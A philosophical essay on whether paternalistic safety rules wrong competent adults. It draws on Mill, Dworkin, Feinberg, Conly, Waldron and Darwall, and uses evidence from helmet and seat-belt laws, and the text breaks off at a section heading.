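# Paternalism, safety and human dignity: is it wrong to take away choices to keep people safe?

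## What makes a safety measure paternalistic

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because someone thinks it will be good for them. Liberty here roughly means having options open, and autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgment. For example, town councils close beaches when no lifeguard is on duty, governments make workers pay into pension schemes, and doctors have sometimes kept a diagnosis from a patient to spare them distress. Safety from harms like drowning is part of a person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes. Philosophers disagree about whether people can still have a complaint against a rule that removes a choice if the rule does keep them safer.

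Immanuel Kant wrote in 1793 that a government modelled on a father's benevolence toward his children would be the worst despotism imaginable, a remark that the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope (2004) cites in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* as an early discussion of paternalism. The word "paternalism", from the Latin for father, came into use only in the late nineteenth century. According to the philosopher Kalle Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, people then applied it mostly to the benevolence of kings, factory owners and slave owners toward those beneath them. People still often use it as a reproach, but many philosophers prefer a neutral definition, so that two people can agree that a rule is paternalistic while disagreeing about whether it is wrong.

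### Three conditions

The most widely used definition comes from the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* he proposes that one party acts paternalistically toward another when three things hold:

1. The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The one who interferes does so only out of a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise serve that person's interests, values or good.

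Force, threats and lies plainly meet the first condition. In Dworkin's borderline case, a father thinks one of his children is hopeless with money, so he leaves that child's share of the inheritance to a sibling, with instructions to spend it for the child's benefit. His motive is paternalistic, but the child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. Grill's discussion shows why the condition mentions autonomy as well as liberty. Doctors who give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusion, close off no option that the patient could have taken at that moment, but they do replace the patient's judgment with their own. Even so, people can complain of interference only in matters that are rightly theirs to control, and Grill calls the limits of that area "largely an unsolved puzzle".

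Giving people information usually falls outside the condition. Dworkin illustrated this with loans in his original essay, *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s. A law that makes lenders state the true rate of interest compels the lender but takes nothing away from the borrower. A cap on the rate may well be paternalistic, because it removes some loans that people would have accepted.

The second condition, acting without consent, covers more than acting against someone's will. On Dworkin's wording, carers who mix medicine into a patient's food without the patient's knowledge meet this condition, because the patient has not agreed to it, even though they have not objected either. A surgeon who removes an organ with the patient's agreement does something far more drastic, but does not act paternalistically.

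The third condition is hard to apply when a legislature passes a rule for paternalistic reasons but other reasons would have been enough to justify it. Whether the rule is paternalistic then depends on whether one looks at the legislators' motives or at what could justify the rule. Grill would like a definition to allow for both. Either way, the condition concerns aims and reasons, not results, so a rule that protects nobody can still be paternalistic. Some writers add a fourth condition, that the paternalist must feel in some way superior to the person interfered with, but Dworkin's three conditions do not require this.

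### Mill's harm principle and the unsafe bridge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may use power over a competent adult, against that adult's will, only to prevent harm to others. The adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may reason or plead with the adult, but they may not use the law or the pressure of public opinion to compel them.

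Mill called his harm principle "one very simple principle", but Dworkin replied that it is at least two. The first, which hardly anyone denies, is that preventing harm to others sometimes justifies compulsion. The second is that a person's own good never justifies it. Such an absolute rule is odd coming from Mill, a utilitarian who judged rules by their effects on happiness and allowed exceptions even to the rule against lying. Dworkin explains it by saying that Mill valued liberty both for its benefits and because people have the standing to make their own choices.

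Mill's principle covers only mentally competent adults. He excluded children and people who still need others to look after them. He also excluded whole societies he considered backward, where he thought a despot might legitimately rule to improve the people. That exemption shows that whom the principle protects depends heavily on who judges whether others are competent yet.

In his best-known example, from the final chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. An officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back. Mill thought this involved no real infringement of liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and the man has no desire to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible but not certain, Mill thought only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others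 should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

Mill does not say explicitly what to do about a man who hears the warning, believes that the bridge will certainly give way, and walks on. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg answers on Mill's behalf. The officer does not know whether the man wants to fall, so he may stop him to find out. If the man still wants to go ahead after a full warning, the decision is his alone.

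Mill's claim that the rescue takes away none of the man's liberty is harder to defend, because the man wants to step on the bridge and someone physically prevents him. Pope therefore says that the rescuer limits the man's liberty but leaves his autonomy intact, since the man never decided to cross a collapsing bridge. This seems more accurate. It also guards against a danger Grill points out, that if rescuers may always appeal to what a person would have wanted with better information, they can excuse much more interference than Mill would have accepted.

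Mill reasoned in the same way about the sale of poisons. He thought the state could require a warning label, because no buyer could wish not to know that the product is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred to have sellers keep a register of who bought what, and why.

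### The varieties of paternalism

The bridge example shows the difference between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalists would stop only choices that are not voluntary enough, such as those made in ignorance or under coercion. They would hold the man back until it was clear that he knew the state of the bridge and meant to cross, and then let him go. Hard paternalists think it may sometimes be right to keep holding him even then. Since most writers accept soft paternalism, they disagree mainly about the hard kind and about how voluntary a choice must be before it should be protected.

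Weak paternalism allows others to correct people's mistakes about the means to their ends, while strong paternalism also allows them to correct the ends themselves. If a man is about to jump from an upstairs window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, a weak paternalist may pull him in, since he doesn't want to be hurt and is mistaken only about means. If he expects to fall but jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may restrain him for having the wrong values.

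Writers often confuse the distinction between weak and strong paternalism with the one between soft and hard. Pope treats "strong" as another word for "hard", and when Feinberg objects to "paternalism of the strong kind" he means what most philosophers now call hard paternalism. Some economists call an intervention "soft" when it is merely mild. But an intervention can be both weak and hard. A woman who wants above all to stay healthy may skip a check-up out of laziness, knowing exactly what she is doing. Forcing her to go would be weak paternalism, because it serves her own goal, and also hard paternalism, because she chose voluntarily.

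Closing a beach when there is no lifeguard is pure paternalism, because it restricts the same swimmers it protects. A ban on making cigarettes is impure, because it restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Dworkin distinguishes this from ordinary prevention of harm to others, such as a ban on releasing pollutants into the air. People who live near a polluting factory cannot choose to avoid its fumes, whereas smokers can choose not to smoke, so the harm from cigarettes requires the victim's cooperation. He says that treating the two cases as alike would be "mistaken theoretically and hypocritical in practice". He suspects that impure paternalism may need a stronger justification than pure paternalism, since the manufacturers lose some liberty for someone else's good.

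The last distinction is between welfare and moral paternalism. Welfare paternalism, such as the beach rule, aims at things like survival, health and freedom from misery. Moral paternalism aims at a person's virtue or character. Missionaries practised it when they forced people to attend religious services to save their souls. Paternalistic safety measures are almost always of the welfare kind.

### Preventing harm to others, and banning what is immoral

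The plainest reason for compulsion is to prevent harm to people who have not agreed to bear it, and a rule with this purpose is not paternalistic, however much it restricts. Compulsion can also help people do what they want but cannot achieve separately. Workers might all want a shorter working week, for example, yet each may gain by working longer while the others stop. A legal limit on hours then carries out the workers' own judgment. Dworkin takes this argument from Mill, and it means that some laws that look paternalistic are closer to enforcing an agreement.

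Legal moralism is the view that the state may prohibit conduct simply because it is wrong or degrading. In 1957 a British government committee recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that such acts damaged the shared morality that holds a society together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that the law should not enforce morality in this way, but he accepted some paternalism because he thought Mill had been too optimistic about how well people judge their own interests. Hart's position depends on a distinction between paternalism and legal moralism.

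Moral paternalism and moralism can be hard to tell apart in practice. A ban on swearing might be meant to protect the speaker's character, which is moral paternalism, or to keep the world from becoming uglier, which is moralism. Disputes over dwarf tossing, a bar-room contest in which performers agree to let others throw them, are partly about which of these reasons motivates a ban. Anyone who believes, as Plato did, that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul can give both reasons for the same ban.

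### Mixed reasons, and a test for them

Few safety laws have only one justification, and Dworkin had trouble finding a purely paternalistic one. When the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle-helmet law, it argued that injured riders might have to be supported at public expense, an argument Dworkin thought very dubious. Bans on drunk driving protect both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road.

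Grill describes two ways of handling such cases. The first is to classify whole laws as paternalistic or not, which requires deciding how large a part the person's own good must play before a law counts as paternalistic. The second is to apply the label to reasons, so that it is paternalistic to count a person's own good as a reason for interfering with that person. The second way suits safety law better because it lets an opponent of paternalism fully support the ban on drunk driving while giving no weight to the driver's own safety as an argument for it.

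One way to isolate the paternalistic part of a rule is to ask whether the rule would still be justified if only the person bound by it could be hurt. For example, a drunk driver might be on a private track with no passengers, nobody obliged to attempt a rescue, and enough money set aside to cover any treatment. Someone who would drop the ban in this case was relying on harm to others, while someone who would keep it because the driver might die is relying on the driver's own good, the reason Mill refused to accept. The beach rule divides in the same way. Part of the case for it may be that struggling swimmers draw rescuers into danger, but if nobody would go in after them, the remaining reason for the rule is to protect the swimmers' own lives.

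The question needs adjusting for impure cases. A ban on making cigarettes binds the manufacturer, who is not injured by other people's smoking, so a literal reading of the question would miss the paternalism. Mill objects to making a product unobtainable because it restricts the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. The buyer therefore counts as one of the people the ban binds, and the question becomes whether the ban would be justified for the sake of someone who smokes alone.

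Deciding what counts as harming others is harder. Mill conceded that whatever affects a person may affect others through that person, and he defined conduct concerning only oneself as conduct whose effects fall on oneself "directly, and in the first instance". A climber who dies may leave a grieving family. Hardly any safety rule depends on paternalism if grief counts as harm to others, but many do if it does not. The test cannot settle whether grief counts, but applying it requires people to state which reason they are relying on. It also identifies moralism, since anyone who would keep a rule even if it prevented no injury to anybody must have a reason other than safety.

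One position holds that a rule supported only by a person's own safety wrongs a competent adult even if it does keep them safe, because it fails to respect their dignity. Dignity here means the standing of someone entitled to decide about their own life. In Feinberg's version, as *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) presents it, people are sovereign over voluntary conduct that concerns only themselves, and the state may not interfere with it, no matter how great the harm or how slight the coercion.

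The opposing position puts survival and welfare first. It holds that preventing harm to the person being restricted is always a good reason for a prohibition. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* states the doctrine, which Feinberg rejected, in these terms. Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) adds that in many cases a government would serve people's own goals better by stopping them from acting on their decisions.

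## The case for putting survival and welfare first

The case for letting safety override choice can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Being alive and unharmed is a condition of enjoying every other good, freedom included.
2. People predictably misjudge risks to themselves.
3. Some rules prevent grave harm at a small cost to liberty.
4. So those rules are justified, even when they bind competent adults for their own good.

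The three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own, because someone could accept them all and still agree with Mill that a person's own good, however great, is the wrong kind of reason for compelling that person. The argument also assumes that a large enough benefit to someone can outweigh an interference with them, which Arneson defends and Feinberg denies. But it makes sense to examine the premises first, because if they fail, the argument fails even for people who accept weighing liberty against safety.

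### Survival as a condition of everything else

The first premise goes back at least to the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He thought that people set up a sovereign (a ruler or ruling body with final authority) to gain security against one another and against outsiders, and give up their natural liberty in exchange. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Safety and security* (2012), notes that Hobbes defined most of his political terms carefully but said surprisingly little about security. He came closest to defining it when he said that a man may think himself secure when he foresees no violence that the sovereign's power could not deter.

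Hobbes's argument supports less paternalism than it seems to. The violence he had in mind comes from other people, so a state could protect its subjects from it without violating Mill's harm principle. Riding a motorcycle without a helmet is not violence against others. Hobbes's argument justifies a helmet law only if survival matters so much that it makes no difference whether the danger comes from someone else or from one's own choices.

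The American philosopher Henry Shue made the premise more precise in his book *Basic Rights* (1980). He defines a right as a justified demand that society guarantee people the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. A right is basic if people cannot enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is basic in this sense. If thugs can beat up anyone who attends a meeting and nobody will stop them, people do not have a real right to meet, even if the constitution guarantees one. As a post on Oxford University Press's blog puts it, "there are no functioning political rights for the prematurely dead." The book's opening chapter, *Security and Subsistence*, describes the right to physical security as a right not to suffer murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault. It then extends the same reasoning to subsistence, which includes clean air and water, enough food, clothing and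 shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

Some critics deny that any right is basic in this sense. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. A kidnap victim has lost her physical security, yet she may still enjoy other rights, such as legal protection of her house from burglars. One could reply, using Shue's definition, that her captors could make her sign the house away, so she still has it but has no guarantee against an obvious threat. This reply works for rights that a captor can extort, but it is less clear that every right can be extorted.

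The larger difficulty for paternalism is that Shue's rights are demands people make on others for their own protection. A right not to be assaulted gives the police a reason to stop an attacker, but not obviously a reason to stop the right-holder from climbing a dangerous cliff. Preventive health care is similar, since people can have a right to have a vaccine available without anyone making them take it.

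### Does a necessary condition outrank everything else?

Even if survival is necessary for every other good, that may not mean it should always win when it conflicts with something else. Waldron makes a similar point about security. In an earlier chapter, *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), he used Shue's analysis to ask whether security might be a precondition of enjoying any rights at all. In *Safety and security* he argues that even if it is, it does not follow that security should have absolute priority.

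One of Waldron's reasons is that a necessary condition is worth supplying only if the other things needed are within reach. To visit the moon, he would have to start training as an astronaut now, but that gives him no reason to start, since he isn't going to the moon anyway. His more important reason is that it would be perverse to value security only for the sake of rights and then devote everything to security and nothing to the rights. People need some balance between securing the conditions for a good and enjoying it, even if somewhat precariously.

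The strength of this case also depends on how much security people already have. An essay in *Azure*, an Israeli journal, defends the "primacy of life" and says that security comes first where people lack it at a basic level, as they did in Baghdad after the invasion of Iraq. But the essay does not favour cutting basic freedoms for small gains in safety in places like London or New York, where people are already fairly safe. This limited priority is much easier to defend than a priority for safety at every level. A person in constant danger of murder can do very little with freedom, while someone whose yearly risk of death falls from three in ten thousand to two could already enjoy it. So the first premise strongly supports bringing people up to some minimum of safety, but gives much weaker support to the next small improvement, which is what most safety rules in rich countries offer.

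Some liberties pass Shue's test as well as security. In a later chapter of the book, *Liberty* (2020 edition), Shue argues that freedom of movement and the liberty to take part in politics are among those that are equally basic. He was opposing a "trade-off" thesis, held by some rulers of poor countries and some of their Western critics, that poor countries could probably feed their people only by restricting liberty. People who cannot take part in decisions have no dependable way to protect their food supply or their safety. Anyone who uses Shue's argument to rank safety above liberty in general therefore leaves out his defence of these liberties. But riding without a helmet is not one of the liberties he names, and it would be hard to show that people need it to enjoy everything else. His argument supports objections to curfews and confinement more than objections to helmet laws.

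Waldron points out that many people value staying alive for itself and will fight to go on living even when they have little prospect of enjoyment or autonomy. This helps the case for safety because, even if survival is only one of several conditions necessary for other goods, that is not the only reason it matters to these people.

### Conly on people's mistakes

Conly's argument depends mainly on the second premise. She thinks that people respect autonomy because they believe each adult is well suited to run their own life, and she argues that psychology and behavioural economics have undermined this belief. For example, people who are equally free to keep or change a default tend to keep it, because they expect to feel worse about a bad result if they caused it by acting. A man who always buys the same lottery number may realise that lotteries are a waste of money and still buy his ticket,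 for fear that the number will come up the one week he doesn't. According to research that Conly cites, however, people in the long run regret the things they failed to do more than the things they did.

Education does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Conly points out that about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, after decades of warnings and taxes, and that most of them probably wished they didn't. Many people who ride without a helmet only "sort of know", as she puts it, that it is dangerous. They can repeat the facts without vividly imagining life after a brain injury. Conly thinks people are in this half-informed state most of the time, which makes it hard to separate informed choices from uninformed ones.

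Conly's central analogy is a man about to drink anti-freeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he refuses to believe a warning, she would grab his arm, and she thinks it would be cruel to let him drink it out of respect for his decision. She holds that smoking and ruinous borrowing are essentially similar, since in each case an error in thinking is about to seriously harm someone.

The analogy is weaker than she suggests. The drinker is wrong about what is in the bottle, so he resembles the man on Mill's bridge, and a soft paternalist would stop him too. Many smokers know what is in a cigarette and roughly what it does. Some may give too little weight to a distant illness, while others may like smoking enough to accept the risk, and an observer cannot tell them apart. Evidence that people reason badly shows that mistakes are common but not which choices are mistakes, and the people who write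 the rules have the same weaknesses. Conly accepts this last point and takes it as a reason for democratic control, since shared weaknesses give no group a claim to rule over others. A legislature can also take its time to study a risk, whereas a smoker decides while he wants a cigarette.

### Four conditions for compulsion

Conly does not want to ban everything dangerous. She sets four conditions for coercive paternalism, by which she means laws that force people to do what is good for them:

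1. The activity must really conflict with the person's own long-term ends.
2. The measure must work.
3. Its benefits must exceed its costs, both material and psychological.
4. It must be the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

The first condition makes this a form of weak paternalism, since it does not try to change people's ends. Conly cannot understand why anyone collects license plates, but she would let collectors spend their money as they like. The second condition has two stages, so a ban on cupcakes would have to get rid of cupcakes and then improve people's health. It would fail if people ate layer cake instead.

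The fourth condition is more controversial than it looks. Gerald Dworkin argued in his early essay that if society can reach the same goal without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. Conly rejects this rule. She thinks constant hectoring to make the right choice can be more unpleasant than a simple prohibition, so governments should not always try giving information first. Dworkin gives liberty a special weight, so saving money does not easily justify restricting it, whereas Conly weighs liberty like any other consideration.

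Conly's clearest example of a success is New York City's ban on added trans fats in restaurants, which was fully in force in 2008. Trans fats are industrially altered fats that raise the risk of heart disease. According to research Conly cites, women's rate of heart disease rises by 23 percent when trans fats supply an extra 2 percent of their calories. The city first ran a year-long campaign asking restaurants to stop using them, but among the restaurants that inspectors could check, the share using them stayed at about half. The ban then brought that share below 2 percent. Some had feared that restaurants would switch to equally harmful fats, but they did not. When Conly wrote, it was too early to measure the effect on health in New York, though heart disease seemed to have fallen in Denmark, which had acted earlier.

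The trans-fat ban meets Conly's conditions easily because almost nobody wants trans fats. Diners go on eating the same pastries and may not notice any difference. The ban also restricts cooks to protect their customers, who often don't know which fat the kitchen uses. The ban is therefore a poor guide to rules against things that people knowingly enjoy. Conly would not bring back the prohibition of alcohol, because she thinks that alcohol's benefits outweigh its dangers and that a ban would not work. Feinberg worried that anyone who accepts a little paternalism will end up banning whiskey, cigarettes and fried food. Conly agrees that the reasons for seat-belt laws apply to much more than seat belts, but she decides where to stop by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each rule.

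### What helmet and seat-belt laws achieve

Helmet and seat-belt laws are a harder test because some of the people they bind object strongly. *A broader liberty* (2009), an article on Mill and public health, uses them to defend hard paternalism. It argues that counting the lives saved across a whole population makes paternalism plausible for measures that place no truly significant burden on anyone's liberty. How many lives such laws save is an empirical question.

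Helmets protect riders who crash. *Helmets for preventing injury in motorcycle riders* (Liu et al., 2008) reviewed 61 observational studies. The better ones indicated that a helmet cuts a crashing rider's risk of death by about 42 percent and of head injury by about 69 percent. Researchers can't randomly assign riders to crash with or without a helmet, so part of the difference may come from helmet wearers riding more carefully and having milder crashes. But the effect on head injuries is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

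A helmet law saves lives only if it leads riders to wear helmets when they otherwise would not. Changes to American state laws provide a test. In 1977 nearly all states required every rider to wear a helmet. After Congress dropped the federal incentive to keep such laws in 1995, many states weakened or abolished theirs, and by 2020 only 19 states and the District of Columbia still covered all riders. Florida changed its law in 2000 to exempt riders aged 21 and over who carried at least $10,000 of medical insurance. In *Florida's Weakened Motorcycle Helmet Law*, Kyrychenko and McCartt (2006) compared the two years before the change with the two years after it. Deaths rose by a quarter, from about 31 to about 39 for every 1,000 motorcyclists in crashes, and they estimated that the old law would have prevented 117 deaths in 2001 and 2002. Measuring deaths among motorcyclists in crashes removes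 the effect of motorcycling's growing popularity at the time, but it would miss any change in how often riders crash.

That last possibility matters more for seat belts, because some economists have argued that drivers who feel safer drive more carelessly and endanger pedestrians. Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) by following belt use and road deaths across the American states over time. They found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by considerably less than the federal road-safety agency had assumed, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. So these laws meet Conly's second condition. Her third is harder to check, because nobody records how much a rider loses by wearing a helmet he doesn't want.

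### Ten lives among 100,000 riders

In a made-up example, 30 of 100,000 riders die each year without a helmet rule and 20 die with one. Weighing the rule means comparing the ten lives it saves each year with the restriction it places on the 99,970 riders who would have survived the year without it.

Nobody can say in advance which ten riders the rule will save. It lowers each rider's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which adds up to about 3 in 1,000 over thirty years of riding. The third premise, that some rules "prevent grave harm", is plainly true for the group as a whole, but for each rider the rule makes an unlikely disaster somewhat less likely.

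A rough calculation can also compare the welfare riders lose by wearing helmets with the welfare gained from the lives saved. If each rider spends 200 hours a year on the road, the group wears helmets for 20 million hours, or two million hours for each life saved. A rider whom the rule saves might live another forty years, which is about 234,000 waking hours. The loss and the gain are therefore equal if a helmet makes each hour of riding worse by about 12 percent of the value of an ordinary waking hour. Most riders probably lose much less, and the calculation leaves out the brain injuries that helmets prevent. But a few people ride mainly to feel the wind in their hair and may lose more.

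The result also depends on what riders would do without a rule. If 60,000 of them would wear helmets anyway, the rule changes the behaviour of only 40,000, including all ten of the people it saves. Each of the 40,000 then has their risk reduced by 1 in 4,000. The helmet would have to spoil nearly 30 percent of an hour's value before the rule did more harm than good, so on these figures the rule is worthwhile.

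However, they include only discomfort and lost pleasure. The 60,000 willing wearers lose neither, but the rule takes the choice away from them too. If losing that choice matters in itself, the total leaves out a harm to every rider.

The sum also assumes that it is right to add up gains and losses across different people. Hobbes seems to have thought so, at least for rulers. He held that since a sovereign can act only through general laws, it has done its duty if it tries to secure the welfare of as many people as possible for as long as possible. Waldron doubts that this settles how to distribute security, since everyone might instead be guaranteed a minimum level of it. This doubt is most serious when the state makes some people safer by endangering others. A helmet rule gives every rider some protection without endangering others, but the burden is greatest for those who hate helmets the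 most.

### Which safety rules people resist

Protest might be one way to measure this missing harm. Historically, the most paternalistic rules have not met the most opposition, though we would expect them to if people especially resented rules made for their own good.

Some plainly paternalistic rules have met almost no resistance. American regulations have required seat belts for airline passengers since 1926, and hardly anyone has demanded the freedom to fly without one. Armies make soldiers wear helmets, and construction firms have made workers wear hard hats since the 1930s, without any organised opposition. By contrast, some of the angriest campaigns have been against rules that mainly protect other people. A secretive British group claimed to have destroyed 600 speed cameras, on the grounds that the cameras' real purpose was to raise money. Opponents of drunk-driving laws and roadside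 breath tests have also appealed to individual freedom, although a drunk driver is an obvious danger to others.

Opposition to safety laws also fades. When Parliament debated the Public Health Act of 1848, which let British local authorities manage water and sewers, critics called it despotic. In 1880 opponents of compensation for injured workers said the state should let men make their own bargains with their employers. Few people would now oppose laws that keep drinking water clean. Opposition to compulsory seat belts in cars also faded in most countries after the Australian state of Victoria first required them in 1970.

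Habit explains much of this. People put up with rules more easily in places where they already expect instructions, such as an aircraft or a building site, and they resist when a rule interrupts a settled routine. The strength of a protest is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule wrongs the people it protects. It is also a poor measure of Conly's psychological costs, since those may shrink within a few years. Later acceptance does not prove that a rule was right either, because people can get used to bad rules as well as good ones, and a rule could be disrespectful even if nobody complained.

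### What "safety" means

So far we have treated people as safe to the extent that they are alive, unharmed and in no danger of being killed or injured. Waldron calls this the pure safety conception of security. He was writing about terrorism, where death and injury are the obvious things to count. He thinks any account of security must include physical safety, but that physical safety alone leaves out too much. The later article *Moral Security* also treats it as necessary but insufficient.

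The first omission is people's way of life. In Waldron's view, someone who survives by spending much of the day in a sealed room is not secure, and neither is someone whose daily routine is protected but who must give up ordinary hopes such as a career or a family. The second omission is freedom from fear, which he treats as part of security in its own right. This creates a problem, because people's fear does not match the actual risk. If Americans fear terrorism as much as people in a far more dangerous country reasonably would, it seems condescending to ignore them, but measures that calm them may badly harm others. Waldron would rather admit the problem than define security so as to avoid it. It is also a problem for the safety-first argument, which holds that people's misjudgement of risk justifies overriding their choices, because the same misjudgement distorts their fears.

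The third omission is assurance. Waldron argues that people must be able to count on safety in advance, not just turn out to have been safe, because they want to do things with their lives. He takes this from the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who thought that expectation lets people form a "general plan of conduct" and so connects the separate moments of their lives. If safety is valuable partly because it lets people make plans, a protector has some reason not to disrupt the plans they have already made.

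As Waldron notes, Hobbes says in *On the Citizen* that safety means more than "mere survival" and includes as much happiness as people's circumstances allow, so he did not hold the pure safety conception either. In the example of the 100,000 riders, if only survival counts, the helmet rule does not go far enough, because a ban on motorcycles would save most or all of the other twenty as well. If safety includes happiness, the ban may make people less safe overall, since it would take a valued activity from all 100,000. Conly's conditions would probably rule out the ban too, since she considers the enjoyment of skiing a good reason to let people do something dangerous.

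The wider meaning of safety makes it more plausible to put safety first, but it also makes "safety first" less useful as an argument against liberty. Once safety includes a way of life and the power to make plans, it already covers some of what opponents of paternalism want to protect. Waldron warns against stretching the word so far that the conflict disappears. Losing the choice of whether to wear a helmet is still a different loss from losing one's life. In its most defensible form, the argument puts welfare first and treats survival as a very large part of welfare. How many rules it supports depends on how much of a good life consists in making one's own choices.

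## Autonomy as a benefit and as a right to decide

If making one's own choices is part of living well, anyone who takes a choice away has to weigh that loss against the safety gained. Opponents of paternalism often consider this weighing insufficient, because they think competent adults have a right to decide. Both sides can say they care about autonomy, because the word has several meanings.

### Capacity, achievement and claim

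*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) reports that Feinberg identified at least four meanings of autonomy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights expressing sovereignty over oneself. The condition and the ideal can be grouped here as an achievement, which people reach to different degrees. A woman may be perfectly able to manage her money but let her brother do it out of habit. She has the capacity for financial autonomy but has not achieved it. She also has a right to control her account, so her bank may not hand it to her brother just because he is better with money.

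A helmet law doesn't reduce a rider's capacity to make decisions, and it may protect that capacity, since a brain injury can destroy it. He also keeps nearly as much control over his life, because he still decides almost everything else. But if he has a right to decide what he wears on his own head, the law overrides that right completely. People who disagree about whether helmet laws protect or violate autonomy may therefore both be right, if they mean different things by autonomy.

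Capacity and achievement come in degrees, so it is hard to see why everyone should have the same claim to decide for themselves. Arneson raises this objection to theories that base people's equal moral standing on their ability to reflect and choose sensibly, since some people are much better at this than others. The usual answer is that everyone above a certain threshold of ability has the same claim, just as well-informed voters get no more votes than other voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an adult may be under pressures that severely limit her independence but still be able to think over her options. Overruling such a person for her own good, even if justified, shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes.

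### Mill's reasons for leaving people free

Mill gives three main reasons in *On Liberty* for letting adults run their own lives. One is that they usually know their own good best. He says ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. When the public interferes in someone's personal conduct, he writes, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place."

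Mill also thinks that choosing develops people's faculties. Judgment and self-control, like muscles, grow stronger only with use, and someone who just follows custom gets no practice. He admits that such a person might be guided along a good path and "kept out of harm's way", but asks what that person would then be worth as a human being.

Finally, Mill holds that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if it is not the best in itself. A man can get a coat that fits only if it is made to measure or he has a warehouse full of coats to choose from, and Mill thinks it is no easier to fit him with a life.

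The argument from knowledge is strong on questions of taste but weak on questions of probability. A motorcyclist knows better than any official how much he enjoys riding without a helmet, but he probably does not know his chance of a fatal head injury better than a road-safety agency does. Mill's argument also depends on the odds that interference will go wrong, so it is weaker wherever officials have a good record, as they did with trans fats in New York.

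People develop their faculties by making choices, which is a good reason not to manage someone's whole life. If parents decide when their grown-up son gets up, whom he sees and what he spends, he will have few decisions left to practise on. The same argument is much weaker against a single rule. A seat belt law doesn't weaken anyone's judgment, and it saves people who can then go on developing their faculties.

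The value of a life being one's own is harder for a paternalist to deal with. Officials cannot provide it by imposing even the best life on someone, because that life would no longer be the person's own. Still, this value counts both for and against a restriction. A helmet rule takes one choice from every rider, but it also gives those it saves many more years of living in their own way.

All three reasons therefore make liberty valuable for the good it does, and they weaken wherever a restriction reliably does more good. Mill would have accepted this description, since he said that he would not rely on any idea of abstract right independent of utility. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, distinguishes two ways for a utilitarian to value autonomy. For a follower of Bentham, it is only a means to pleasure. Mill seems to go further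 and treat it as a part of happiness, but on his view happiness is still what people ought to promote. Dworkin may be right that Mill also cared about people's standing to choose. If so, Mill needed a further reason for it, because these three do not justify it.

### The daughter and the broccoli

Darwall thinks we have a reason to respect people's choices that does not depend on their welfare. He calls this autonomy as a claim or demand, in contrast to autonomy as a benefit. His main example is a family meal. When a small child protests against eating something healthy, her parents may give the protest little or no weight in itself. They should consider how unpleasant the meal will be for her and what insisting will do in the long run, but these are questions about her welfare. If she visits her parents in middle age and they keep urging her to eat her broccoli after she has objected, they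 treat her disrespectfully.

One explanation is that making her own decisions matters more to her happiness now than it did when she was four. Darwall agrees, and says that parents who cared only about her welfare should usually leave her alone for that reason. But he then supposes that her parents have weighed her independence against her diet and concluded that she will be better off in the long run if they push her into eating her greens. They would almost certainly be mistaken, but Darwall argues that she could object even if they were right, because in treating the matter as a calculation about her welfare, they have already had "one or two thoughts too many".

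This is why Darwall says that the wrong is primarily a failure of respect. If it were a mistake about her welfare, parents with perfect information would have nothing to apologise for. Darwall thinks they would still be ignoring her authority to demand, within certain limits, that others let her make her own choices. He takes up the philosopher Seanna Shiffrin's suggestion that the worst thing about paternalism is that the paternalist substitutes his own judgment for the other person's, and so fails to treat that person as an equal.

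Darwall illustrates the difference with two replies the daughter could make. She could argue that she would be happier choosing her own meals, which would give her parents the same kind of reason that anyone able to make her happier would have. Or she could tell them to back off, which gives them a reason that depends on her authority to make the demand, and makes them answerable to her if they ignore it. Other people may blame the parents too, but the daughter has a special standing to complain, which the parents can acknowledge by apologising to her. Darwall compares this with John Locke's view that, where there is no government, anyone may punish a wrongdoer but only the victims, or people acting for them, may exact compensation.

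The parents in this example only urge, which Mill's harm principle allows, so Darwall objects to more than Mill does. If urging can be disrespectful, forcing someone is presumably even more disrespectful.

However, very little depends on whether the daughter eats her broccoli. If she had diabetes and had stopped taking her insulin, most people would expect her parents to press her hard, and would not think they owed her an apology. This is consistent with Darwall's view, since he says that the authority has limits. But his example is better evidence that respect is a separate consideration than that it is an important one.

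### Interfering with A to protect C

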